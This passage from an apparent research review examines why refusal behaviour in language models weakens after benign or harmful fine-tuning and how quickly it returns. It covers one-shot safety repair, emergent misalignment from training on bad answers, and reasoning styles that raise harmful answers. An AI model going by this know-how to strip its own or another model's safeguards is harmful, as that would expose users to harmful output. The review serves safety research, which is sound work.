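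Fine-tuning can weaken or improve other skills learned after pretraining. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on reasoning, medical conversations, code and tool use. All four tasks lowered both safety and scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. The IFEval drops were largest after the reasoning and medical data. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on randomly chosen medical exam questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 6.9 points. When they trained it on empathetic conversations instead, its accuracy on math problems rose by 6.4 points. They didn't track refusal in these comparisons.

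Published models show the same pattern. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) scored public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen on safety, cybersecurity misuse, over-refusal and general ability. General ability fell by an average of 9.5 points for Llama and 9.2 for Qwen, and the paper concludes that the damage is "not a uniform safety collapse". Over-refusal scores improved by about 2.6 points for Llama but worsened by 20.1 for Qwen. If that score counts only refusals, the Qwen models refused harmless requests more often after fine-tuning, whereas we'd expect a model that had learned to answer everything to refuse them less often.

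I think it's hard to look at all this and conclude that benign fine-tuning singles out refusal.

 

Most of these measurements, though, are at least as consistent with the model losing access to skills as with the skills being erased, because the skills that declined most were often those whose answers looked least like the new training data.

### Skills taught just before the fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues came closest to a proper control by teaching models something new before fine-tuning them. They gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 examples. They trained other copies on SciQ, a set of science questions, or on MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles. Then they fine-tuned every copy on 100 Alpaca examples. In the table, safety is the share of harmful requests that the model did not answer harmfully.

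| Model | Skill | Original model | After teaching | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Science questions | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama | News | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Llama | Safety | 93.8 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Qwen | Science questions | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen | News | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen | Safety | 92.7 | 100 | 32.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts safety disproportionately, and the gap between safety and the control skills is large. But the models learned very little from the control training, and the only sizable gain was Qwen's on news. Llama got slightly worse at science questions during that training, so its later 13.5-point drop on them mostly reflects a loss of older knowledge.

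Training raised Qwen's news score and its safety score by 7.3 points each. The Alpaca examples then lowered the news score by 1.5 points and the safety score by 67.5. Simple forgetting of the most recent training can't explain this, because most of the lost safety was already present in the original model. It must have come from the developers' post-training, which happened before the news training.

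The results were different on two other safety tests. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, extra safety training raised a model's score from 44.8 to 90.5, and fine-tuning on the 100 examples lowered it to 47.0. On WildChat, the score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, then fell to 27.0. Fine-tuning removed most of the recent gain on both tests but didn't lower the scores below their starting values, as expected under either reversion or ordinary forgetting of recent learning.

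### What a fair control skill needs

News and science questions are a poor control for refusal because they test facts, while refusal is a rule about how to respond to a certain kind of request. A good control would be another rule, about as narrow as refusal, that the model learned in the same training run from the same number of examples. General benchmarks meet none of these conditions. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%, while the MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. But this mainly compares behavior learned in post-training with knowledge learned in pretraining.

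How a skill is scored matters as much as which skill is chosen. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero, and its scores on harmful requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average is 1, the model refuses 84% of the time, and lowering every score by 1 cuts this to 50%. If the average is 3, the same change cuts refusals only from 99.9% to 97.7%. Scoring each response as simply a refusal or not would therefore show a loss of 34 points in one case and 2 in the other, even though the internal change was the same. Researchers could avoid this by measuring, for both skills, how much more likely the model is to produce the trained response than the alternative. They also have to check that answers are coherent, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend.

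The new data also must not give the model practice in the control skill. Alpaca contains many factual questions and almost no refusals, so it may have helped Guo and colleagues' models retain their science and news skills.

Admitting ignorance is the most natural skill to compare with refusing harmful requests, because models learn it in post-training, it applies to a narrow set of questions, and it often takes the form of a refusal. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. The model became much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions, but largely recovered within 60 steps of training on honesty data. So refusing harmful requests isn't uniquely fragile. However, every HotpotQA question has an answer, so training on it may push the model away from admitting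 ignorance, just as training on ordinary instructions may push it away from refusing. The result is therefore equally consistent with the model forgetting the skill and with the training data working against it.

An artificial skill would work better. Researchers could teach a model to answer questions about rivers in rhyme, along with teaching it to refuse harmful requests and use the invented date notation described earlier. They would then fine-tune it on data with no rivers, dates or harmful requests. If only refusal declined, the fine-tuning would have to be counteracting refusal in particular. If rhyming also declined but the date notation did not, the cause would more likely be a general pressure toward plain, direct answers. A decline in all three would point to forgetting or reversion.

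### When reasoning and safety compete

Reasoning is an imperfect control because it may interfere with refusal directly. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe "reasoning-induced misalignment", in which models become more willing to help with harmful requests as their reasoning improves. They fine-tuned eight models on three math datasets. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of about 1 percentage point after MATH401, about 1 point after MATH500 and about 5 points after GSM8K. After GSM8K, the share rose by 14.2 points for Mixtral-8x7B but changed by less than 1 point for four other models.

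A control dataset tested whether math text alone was responsible. It used the same questions, but the model only had to copy earlier information. Harmful answers fell by 0.05 points with this dataset and rose by 5.27 points with the reasoning version. This suggests that the reasoning matters. But copying is easy to predict and probably produces much smaller updates, so the two datasets differ in how much the model learns as well as in what it learns.

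A second comparison handles this better. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to edit worked solutions to either include or avoid what they call effort-minimizing patterns, such as seeking confirmation of a first guess or following only part of an instruction. The two sets of solutions had similar lengths. Across the eight models, harmful answers rose by an average of about 15 points after training on solutions with the patterns and about 2 points after training on solutions without them. In five models, training on the solutions without the patterns reduced harmful answers. None of the solutions in either set contained harmful content or wrong answers, so the style of reasoning in benign data can evidently make a large difference to how often a model answers harmfully.

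Refusal can also weaken without any training. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time with its step-by-step thinking mode off and 23.1% with it on. The weights are identical in both modes, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Yan and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, components that control which earlier text the model draws on. With thinking off, some heads focus on the empty space where the reasoning would go, and disabling them weakened refusal. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to reason at length might therefore reduce refusals partly by making it answer in a riskier mode.

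The researchers identified individual neurons that refusal depends on and found that math training changed these more than it changed control neurons. They also measured "entanglement", which is high when safety falls and math performance rises within the same group of neurons, and found that it correlates strongly with forgetting across tasks. Competition for shared neurons is the classic cause of catastrophic forgetting, as in the networks that learned sums in 1989, although the researchers present it as going beyond catastrophic forgetting. Such competition doesn't require the update to reverse the safety change. Some of the correlation may be automatic, because entanglement includes the fall in safety. Comparing these neurons with those behind a third skill, such as following formatting instructions, would show whether math competes with refusal in particular.

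### Capability after training on misaligned answers

Harmful fine-tuning is designed to oppose safety training. If that opposition causes most of the loss of safety, other skills should survive. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures misalignment separately from capability. The benchmark covers emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets of narrow bad behavior and tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out prompts from the same domain as the training data.

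The score for each behavior is the change divided by how much worse the behavior could have become. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 points out of a possible 80. Capability is the average score on science questions, math problems and IFEval. The other columns below show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
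|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Capability changed by less than 2 points in six of the eight models, including several that became clearly more misaligned. Domingues and colleagues flag a result as possibly confounded when capability drops by more than 5 points, as it did for Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. The content of the answers therefore caused the misalignment, as opposition predicts.

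There was some general damage, though. Six models gave far fewer coherent answers, and the misalignment scores cover only the coherent ones. A gain in math could also have offset a fall in instruction following in the capability average. Refusal rates barely changed, even though these models became more deceptive or abusive. The benchmark is good evidence that bad training answers can change a model's behavior without reducing its abilities, but it is weaker evidence about why refusals disappear.

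### Whether lost skills come back together

If fine-tuning hides several skills through one common change, repairing one should help the others. But restoring refusal doesn't seem to restore general knowledge. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, one safety-trained Llama model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 30.6%. Guo and colleagues restored its refusals with 50 safety examples, but MMLU rose only to 32.7%. For the matching Qwen model, the score fell from 74.0% to 49.3% and recovered to 53.6%. In the models with more safety training, the repair lowered scores on BoolQ's reading questions by 11 to 13 points. At least some of the damage to knowledge was therefore separate from the damage to refusal. The retests covered only general benchmarks, though, so they don't show what would happen to another post-training skill.

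Averaging weights does restore skills together. Farn and colleagues combined each fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, for instance, the merged model keeps half of each change from fine-tuning. Merging brought both safety and IFEval scores close to their original levels, usually without hurting the new task. Farn and colleagues describe the problem as catastrophic forgetting, but merging would undo part of any harmful update, whatever its cause. *SafeMERGE* (2025) found that a related method, which adds the aligned model's weights to the fine-tuned model's, also erased some of what the model had just learned.

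A more targeted repair also affected ordinary prompts. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared a repaired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the original by correlating their losses on individual examples. The correlation reached 0.996 on harmful prompts by the third step, and it rose from 0.014 to 0.460 on ordinary Dolly prompts. Some ordinary behavior apparently returned along with safety, although similar losses don't prove that any particular skill came back. The starting value of 0.014 is surprisingly low for two versions of one model, since loss usually depends heavily on the text.

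The self-distillation experiments provide evidence on the reverse case, whether practicing another skill protects refusal. Before training, the model rewrote each reference answer in its own words, which kept the data close to its usual style. With rewritten Alpaca answers, the win rate stayed at 65.1% and safe answers under jailbreaks at 86.2%, so both skills survived almost intact. With rewritten GSM8K answers, the win rate was 66.7%, slightly above where it started, but safe answers under jailbreaks still fell to 65.6%. Ordinary GSM8K training lowered them to 54.8%, so rewriting prevented only about a third of the drop. Preserving conversation therefore doesn't guarantee preserving refusal. However, the experiments tested only prevention, not whether a model that had already lost its refusals could be repaired.

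No one seems to have directly tested whether refusals and other lost skills recover together. Researchers could start with a model that has lost both its refusals and the rhyming rule, then retrain one copy on 50 refusals, another on 50 rhymes about rivers, and a third on 50 ordinary answers written by the original aligned model. If training on either skill restored both, a common change had probably hidden them. If it restored only the skill being trained, the two losses would be separate, as opposition predicts, though separate erasure could produce the same result. The third copy would show whether any examples in the model's old style are enough. A quicker test could take the models that Shi and colleagues retrained to admit ignorance and check whether they also refuse more harmful requests after those 60 steps.

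## How quickly lost safety comes back

Fast relearning points to a hidden memory only if a model that never had the behavior would learn it more slowly. Psychologists call the proportion of time that earlier learning saves "savings":

$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{T_{\text{relearn}}}{T_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{relearn}}$ is the number of steps a model takes to relearn the lost behavior, and $T_{\text{control}}$ is the number a comparable model takes to learn it for the first time. If a model relearns to refuse in 20 steps and the control needs 200, the savings are 90%. If the control needs only 22 steps, the savings are 9%, and the model relearns quickly almost entirely because refusal is easy to learn.

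The control has to match the first model in everything except its safety training. A model trained on ordinary chats without any refusals, like those Hsiung and colleagues built, and then given the same later fine-tuning is a better control than a raw base model. A base model would inflate the savings because it would have to learn to hold a conversation as well as to refuse. Both models should also start from the same attack success rate and train on the same refusals at the same learning rate. Few studies of lost safety include a control at all.

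### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

To test their idea that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper, Jain and colleagues pretrained small models to count how often a given letter appears in a string, most often the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. They then retrained the models to count *a* again. As a control, they used a model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining and had never learned to count *a*.

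The control needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the higher of two learning rates. Models that had practiced counting *b* a fair amount during pretraining recovered the old skill in 100 to 1,000 steps, 78% to 98% fewer than the control. Models that had rarely seen the *b* task in pretraining took about 3,000 steps, only about 33% fewer. These models were the most likely to have built the new skill on top of the old one, and fine-tuning had disturbed them more.

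The old skill, counting *a*, could also return without retraining. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons made the model better at counting *a* and worse at counting *b*. Deleting neurons gives the model no new examples, so the improvement did not come from relearning the skill.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, using three methods and two learning rates, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. Before being trained to write twists, the control and the two models fine-tuned with one of the three methods all put twists in 12% of their stories, so the comparison between them is the fairest.

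| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, but the control caught up. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. The gap between 44% and 31% would be a difference of two stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

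The ability that came back in these experiments was the one from pretraining, underneath the wrapper. For a safety-trained model, that would be the ability to write harmful text. People often cite the results as evidence that lost refusals are still in the model, but the experiments don't show what happens to a wrapper after later training removes it. A model might relearn the wrapper quickly only because thin wrappers are quick to learn, in which case relearning it would take as long as learning it the first time.

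### Facts that training hides

The biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues has a similar limit. The recovery on questions left out of the retraining is convincing evidence that the facts survived. But the experiment doesn't test how quickly they come back, because the retraining covered roughly 300,000 questions (six facts about each of 50,000 people).

Which part of the training survived also matters. The model had learned the facts in pretraining, and the later question-and-answer training taught it only how to use them, which Zheng and colleagues call "task alignment". They treat performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge, and conclude that the model lost the alignment and kept the knowledge. A pretrained model with no question-and-answer training would presumably pass the same recovery test, because it would get the same training during the test. So the question-answering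 habit, the closest thing in this experiment to refusal, could have been lost completely without changing the result.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, including code completion and math. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero, then rose again while the model trained on later tasks, without any examples from the earlier one. Training on other tasks can't easily restore information that is gone, so this recovery is better evidence of lost access than fast relearning is. However, a later task may have taught some of the same skills.

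Palit and colleagues studied when this kind of recovery happens. In their biography experiment, all the new answers came from one group's pool, so every new fact pushed the model toward that pool. This common shift temporarily hid the other group's facts.

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that rescales a network's internal activations to a fixed size, so a larger common shift leaves less room for the differences between facts. At first this helps with the new facts, because the model's specific guesses about them are wrong. Once the model has learned the specific answers, the common shift obscures them, so training removes it. The old facts then become readable again. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from a simplified model, the collapse was permanent.

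They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on 422 facts that it could already recall. They fine-tuned it either on new facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, or on new facts about real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases. It later recovered and then slowly declined when the new facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real products.

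Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name hints at its maker, as the name of a car model suggests a carmaker. A shift shared by all the new facts would therefore stay useful, and training would not remove it. To check that the old facts were still there, they deleted the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the missing facts, even after training on real products, while deleting a random direction of the same size had no effect. They point out that the two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model.

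None of these experiments involved refusal, but the same mechanism could apply to it. Almost every example in an ordinary instruction dataset rewards a direct answer, so a shared shift toward answering would stay useful throughout training, and any refusals it hid would stay hidden. On data where the shift stopped helping, refusals might come back without any safety examples. This could explain some of the late falls in harmful answers during long fine-tuning on math and science. Testing this would take fairly little compute: delete the strongest direction from a benign fine-tuning update, then check whether refusals return.

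### Restoring refusal with a handful of examples

For refusal itself, the evidence comes mainly from retraining on very few examples. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten of the "absolutely obedient agent" examples, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained the fine-tuned model for another ten epochs on the original model's refusals of ten harmful instructions, and the score rose to about 99%. They argue that ten examples could hardly have cancelled the 100,000 or more that safety training typically uses. Ten refusals are also unlikely to have retaught all of that, but without a control, the result is just as consistent with refusal being very easy to learn.

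Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the repair to a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. An algorithm chose it from 256 candidates. Ten epochs on one example amount to about ten updates. The table shows attack success rates, along with scores on the new task where there was one. (OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the repair of GPT-4.1 used ten.)

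| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After repair | Task score after fine-tuning | Task score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | Database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 85.6 | 85.4 |
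| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Database queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. It also worked when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer. The repair took at most ten epochs in Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, and in the 7B model after training on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. If harmful training gradually erased something that the repair had to rebuild, we'd expect the repair to take longer after more harmful training.

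Repairing a model with a refusal on one topic also restores its refusals on other topics. When Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat with one refusal from a narrow category, the attack success rate across all harmful requests fell from 95.2% to between 0.6% (for a refusal about illegal activity) and 16.4% (for one about malware). Three refusals of vaguer requests, such as how to cause damage, brought the rate to 0.3% or less.

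The repair may have restored the model's old judgment, or it may have taught the model to refuse anything that sounds bad. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on database queries, the repair left its MMLU score at about 45.8% and its MT-Bench score at about 7.2, so it hadn't started refusing everything. But hardly anything in these tests sounds dangerous, and a model could do well on them and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of over-refusal.

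There are signs that the example taught something new. Mistral ended at 16.4%, below the 23.6% it started with, and regaining old refusals can't by itself make a model safer than it originally was. The wording of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals also changed. Before fine-tuning, it turned down a request for bomb-making instructions by explaining the danger and the legal consequences. After the repair, it gave a one-line apology and told the user to follow safety guidelines, which is almost exactly how the training example ended.

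Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of the repair by adding a multiple of the example's main gradient directions directly to the weights. Below about 0.8 times the standard strength, many attacks still succeeded. Above about 1.2 times, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task score dropped quickly. Training on more safety examples also lowered task scores. The repair therefore seems to push the model toward refusing in general, and works well only near the standard strength.

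Another of their examples suggests the opposite. In this one, taken from a public dataset, a user asks the assistant to say something bad and the assistant replies that it didn't understand the question. Although that isn't really a refusal, training on it cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 95.5% to zero and that of Mistral from 98.5% to 19.6%. If the repaired models then gave proper refusals, the example must have reactivated something they already had, because it contained no refusal to copy. If they just said that they didn't understand, they had copied the example, and the attack success rate would also fall. The published scores don't distinguish between these possibilities, but reading a few dozen of the answers probably would.

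It would also help to train the original, undamaged models on the same single example. If the original Mistral's attack success rate also fell to about 16%, from 23.6%, most of the final result would reflect the example's own effect rather than the recovery of lost safety.

### Faster alignment the second time

Huang and colleagues ran the most careful test of savings for safety. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with only a warm-up on Alpaca, so they knew exactly how much safety training each model had received. They first trained the models on Qwen3-8B's safe answers to harmful prompts. They then trained them on unsafe answers until safety fell back to its starting level, which happened quickly however long the first stage had lasted. Finally, they trained them on the safe answers again. Each stage drew on 8,192 examples.

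The comparison depends on all the models being equally unsafe when the third stage begins. Huang and colleagues tested the models at every step near the crossing point and chose the version whose safety rate was within half a percentage point of the original. That margin is tighter than the measurement allows, since a rate based on 1,000 prompts can easily be off by a point or more by chance. But they repeated everything with three random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain a consistent pattern.

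Models with a longer first stage of training became safe again faster. The same happened when the team trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, and when the first stage taught harmful advice and the second corrected it. In that last case, a model that seems corrected can return to giving harmful advice after a few steps of training on it. This faster relearning is evidently a general feature of fine-tuning, not just of safety training.

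These differences in speed are evidence against a complete return to the base model. Huang and colleagues also measured how likely the matched versions of Gemma-2-2B still were to produce the safe answers from the first stage. The base model gave each token in those answers an average probability of about 25%. After the second stage, the average was about 32% for models with 128 steps of early safety training and 35% for those with 1,024 steps. The results were nearly the same for all three seeds.

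Some of that increase may come from the second stage rather than from remembered safety training. The base model used for comparison had gone through neither stage, and training on unsafe answers to similar prompts could also make the safe answers more predictable by teaching the general subject and style. The film review results suggest this, since with positive reviews about 85% of the total gain was already there after the shortest first stage, and the second stage also consisted of reviews. A model that had gone through only the second stage would be a better comparison. The second stage's effect is harder to reconcile with the steady increase in models given longer safety training, unless those models also needed more steps in the second stage.

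The models may also have retained something quite shallow. Suppose two models each refuse 5% of the time. One spreads its refusals evenly over 20 phrasings, while the other, which has had safety training, always uses the phrasing from its training data. For simplicity, assume that each phrasing is a single token and that compliant answers are extremely varied. If both models train on that one phrasing, the second model's refusal rate rises 20 times as fast at first, according to the equation for the driving and rebound forces. The second model has kept a way of wording refusals but may be no better at recognizing harm. Using refusals in a different style for the third stage would show how much of the advantage comes from wording.

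The second stage also used answers that contradicted those in the first. Huang and colleagues did use Alpaca to remove safety in their experiments on narrow refusals, but they didn't report how fast those models relearned. So the best evidence of savings comes from harmful fine-tuning, while the dispute between forgetting and reversal is mostly about benign fine-tuning.

### What fast recovery rules out

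Fast recovery without a control mainly shows that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and phrase a refusal. This rules out damage that destroyed these abilities, but they may come largely from pretraining. In experiments with a control, such as those by Huang and colleagues, faster recovery than the control also rules out complete erasure of the safety training and a complete return to the base model. Loss of access and partial reversal remain possible.

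Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the score $wh-c$ is above zero, where $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Here $w$ is how strongly harm triggers refusal, and $c$ is the model's general tendency to answer. Safety training raises $w$ from 0 to 1. Later fine-tuning can stop the refusals either by raising $c$, which overrides the safety change without undoing it, or by lowering $w$, which undoes part of it.

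| State of the model | $w$ | $c$ | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After safety training | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Access lost | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Safety change partly reversed | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The score on harmful requests must rise by 0.1 in both damaged models and by 0.5 in the untrained one. If each step of retraining raises the score by the same amount, both damaged models recover in a fifth of the original training time, so measuring their speed of recovery could not tell them apart.

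Measuring refusals of harmless requests at every step of a repair would reveal more about the cause than timing the repair does, even in a real network with far more than two adjustable numbers. If retraining raises $w$ and lowers $c$ by equal amounts, the score on harmless requests ends at −1.05 in the model that lost access and −0.45 in the partly reversed one. With more retraining, the partly reversed model would start refusing harmless requests much sooner.

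The most useful missing control would take little compute. After harmful fine-tuning, Hsiung and colleagues' 7B models with and without safety examples differed little in harmfulness. Researchers could train both on the same single refusal for ten epochs. If both became safe equally fast, one-example repair would show how easily chat models learn to refuse, but it would not be evidence that they retain earlier safety training.

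## Measurements inside the network

Models can relearn refusal equally fast whether fine-tuning overrode their safety training or partly undid it, so researchers have to look at what changed inside the network to tell the two apart. Studies that do this often conclude that fine-tuning damages the structure behind refusal, which can mean three things. The update may only change something that refusal depends on. It may move that structure back toward its state before safety training. Or it may move the structure back by more than it disturbs other skills.

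Suppose safety training moved the structure behind refusal ten steps north, and the same post-training moved the structure behind a control skill ten steps north too. Three of the explanations then predict different movements during later fine-tuning:

| Explanation | Structure behind refusal | Structure behind the control skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | 5 steps east | 5 steps west |
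| Reversion toward the base model | 5 steps south | 5 steps south |
| Opposition by the data | 5 steps south | Hardly moves |

The refusal structure can move the same distance under ordinary forgetting as under reversal, so a study that measures only distance can't distinguish them. Measuring the direction of the movement as well separates the two. Distinguishing two kinds of reversal, reversion and opposition, also requires measuring a control skill for comparison.

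### What safety training changes

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* describes in detail the change that a reversal would have to undo. Jain and colleagues trained small models, with about three million weights, on an artificial language. Each input combined two operations with a string of symbols, and the model had to output the transformed string. This imitates requests like "design a bicycle", where "design" is the operation. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is explaining the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is unsafe. Jain and colleagues therefore labeled combinations of operations and symbols as safe or unsafe.

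The models first learned to carry out every instruction. Safety training then taught them to respond to unsafe combinations with a single "null" symbol, which stood for a refusal. The study compared ordinary supervised training with two stronger methods, which also train the model against unsafe answers.

Safety training was a separate stage, so subtracting the weights before it from the weights after it gave the exact change, $\Delta W$. Jain and colleagues looked mainly at layers that expand the activations for each token into a larger set of numbers. There, $\Delta W$ responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and its output lay mostly in directions that the original layer had not used. Later layers therefore received a distinctive signal for unsafe inputs, and the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. In one layer, a single direction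 came to account for 62% of the spread among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

The layer's dimensions make the result about unused directions less surprising. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so its original weights can reach at most a 192-dimensional subspace of the output. On average, a random direction would have at least three-quarters of its squared length outside that subspace. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is more informative, because that training stayed much more within the directions already in use.

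Jain and colleagues also checked the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. Safe and unsafe inputs formed clear clusters in the chat models, and in Llama-2 the weight change again wrote mostly in unused directions. But Meta never released a Llama-2 model with instruction training and no safety training, so the measured change includes everything the model learned in post-training. The Llama layers also have more output dimensions than input dimensions, and the paper doesn't compare their weight changes with those from ordinary instruction training. The clusters are therefore the more convincing result.

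In another experiment, Jain and colleagues multiplied $\Delta W$ by factors from 0 to 1.5 and added the result to the weights from before safety training. The clusters moved steadily apart as the factor increased. With ordinary supervised safety training, factors above 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss of performance on safe inputs. Reducing the factor from 1 to 0 would exactly reverse safety training, removing refusals while barely changing the model's behavior on safe inputs. However, the team didn't fine-tune their models again after safety training, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning moves the weights back along this path.

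In their jailbreak experiments, successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs and hardly triggered $\Delta W$, so the model carried out the unsafe instruction even though its safety training was intact. Fine-tuning might also make ordinary harmful requests resemble safe inputs by changing how earlier layers represent them. The model would then lose access to its safety training without that training being reversed. To test this, researchers could feed activations from the aligned model into a later layer of the fine-tuned one. If refusals returned, the later part of the safety mechanism would still be working.

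### Drift toward an earlier state

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) directly measured movement back toward a model's earlier training. They argue that a long early phase of training has a lasting pull on a model, and that alignment moves the model only a short way from where that phase left it. They define a "reversion direction" in the model's activations, which points from the aligned model back toward a reference point for its earlier training, and calculate the cosine between this direction and the drift that fine-tuning causes.

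The cosine averaged 0.429 after a single update and 0.647 by step 20. Its square gives the backward part's share of the squared movement, which was about 18% at first and 42% by step 20, so most of the movement was still in other directions. The high starting value fits poorly with the alignment instability condition, under which an update begins almost perpendicular to the directions that safety depends on, but that condition concerns weights, not activations.

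These cosines have a sign, so they are evidence that the model moved backward, not just that it moved. To rule out chance, Poppi and Lukas compared them with the cosines of random directions spread evenly over the whole activation space. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile of that baseline.

This baseline is easy to exceed. In 4,096 dimensions, typical for a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, the 99th percentile for random directions is a cosine of only about 0.04. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, and fine-tuning tends to change them along a few common ones. If both the drift and the reversion direction effectively varied in only ten dimensions, the 99th percentile would be about 0.69, higher than both averages.

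A fairer baseline would use directions in which fine-tuning actually moves the model. Researchers could fine-tune the aligned model on several unrelated datasets, such as translations and poems, and measure how similar the resulting changes are. They could also calculate a second reversion direction for a control skill. If benign fine-tuning moved the model along both reversion directions by similar amounts, the model would be losing its post-training in general.

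Poppi and Lukas also intervened in training, which gives better evidence than a cosine similarity alone. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction for 100 steps, harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, and the model learned the new task nearly as well. This counts against the idea that the task data opposes safety training, and fits better with the loss of safety being a side effect of learning the task, whether through reversion or forgetting.

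The block seems to have done more than stop the drift. If it had only removed the backward movement, the final cosine would have been close to zero, but it was −0.211, which means the model had moved forward along the direction, away from its earlier state. Some of the drop in harmfulness could therefore come from strengthening what alignment had taught. Blocking another common direction of drift in the same way would show how much the result depended on the choice of direction. Poppi and Lukas describe their direction as one that partly controls the early stage of reversion, and they don't claim it is a unique safety direction.

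### Insecure code and the base model

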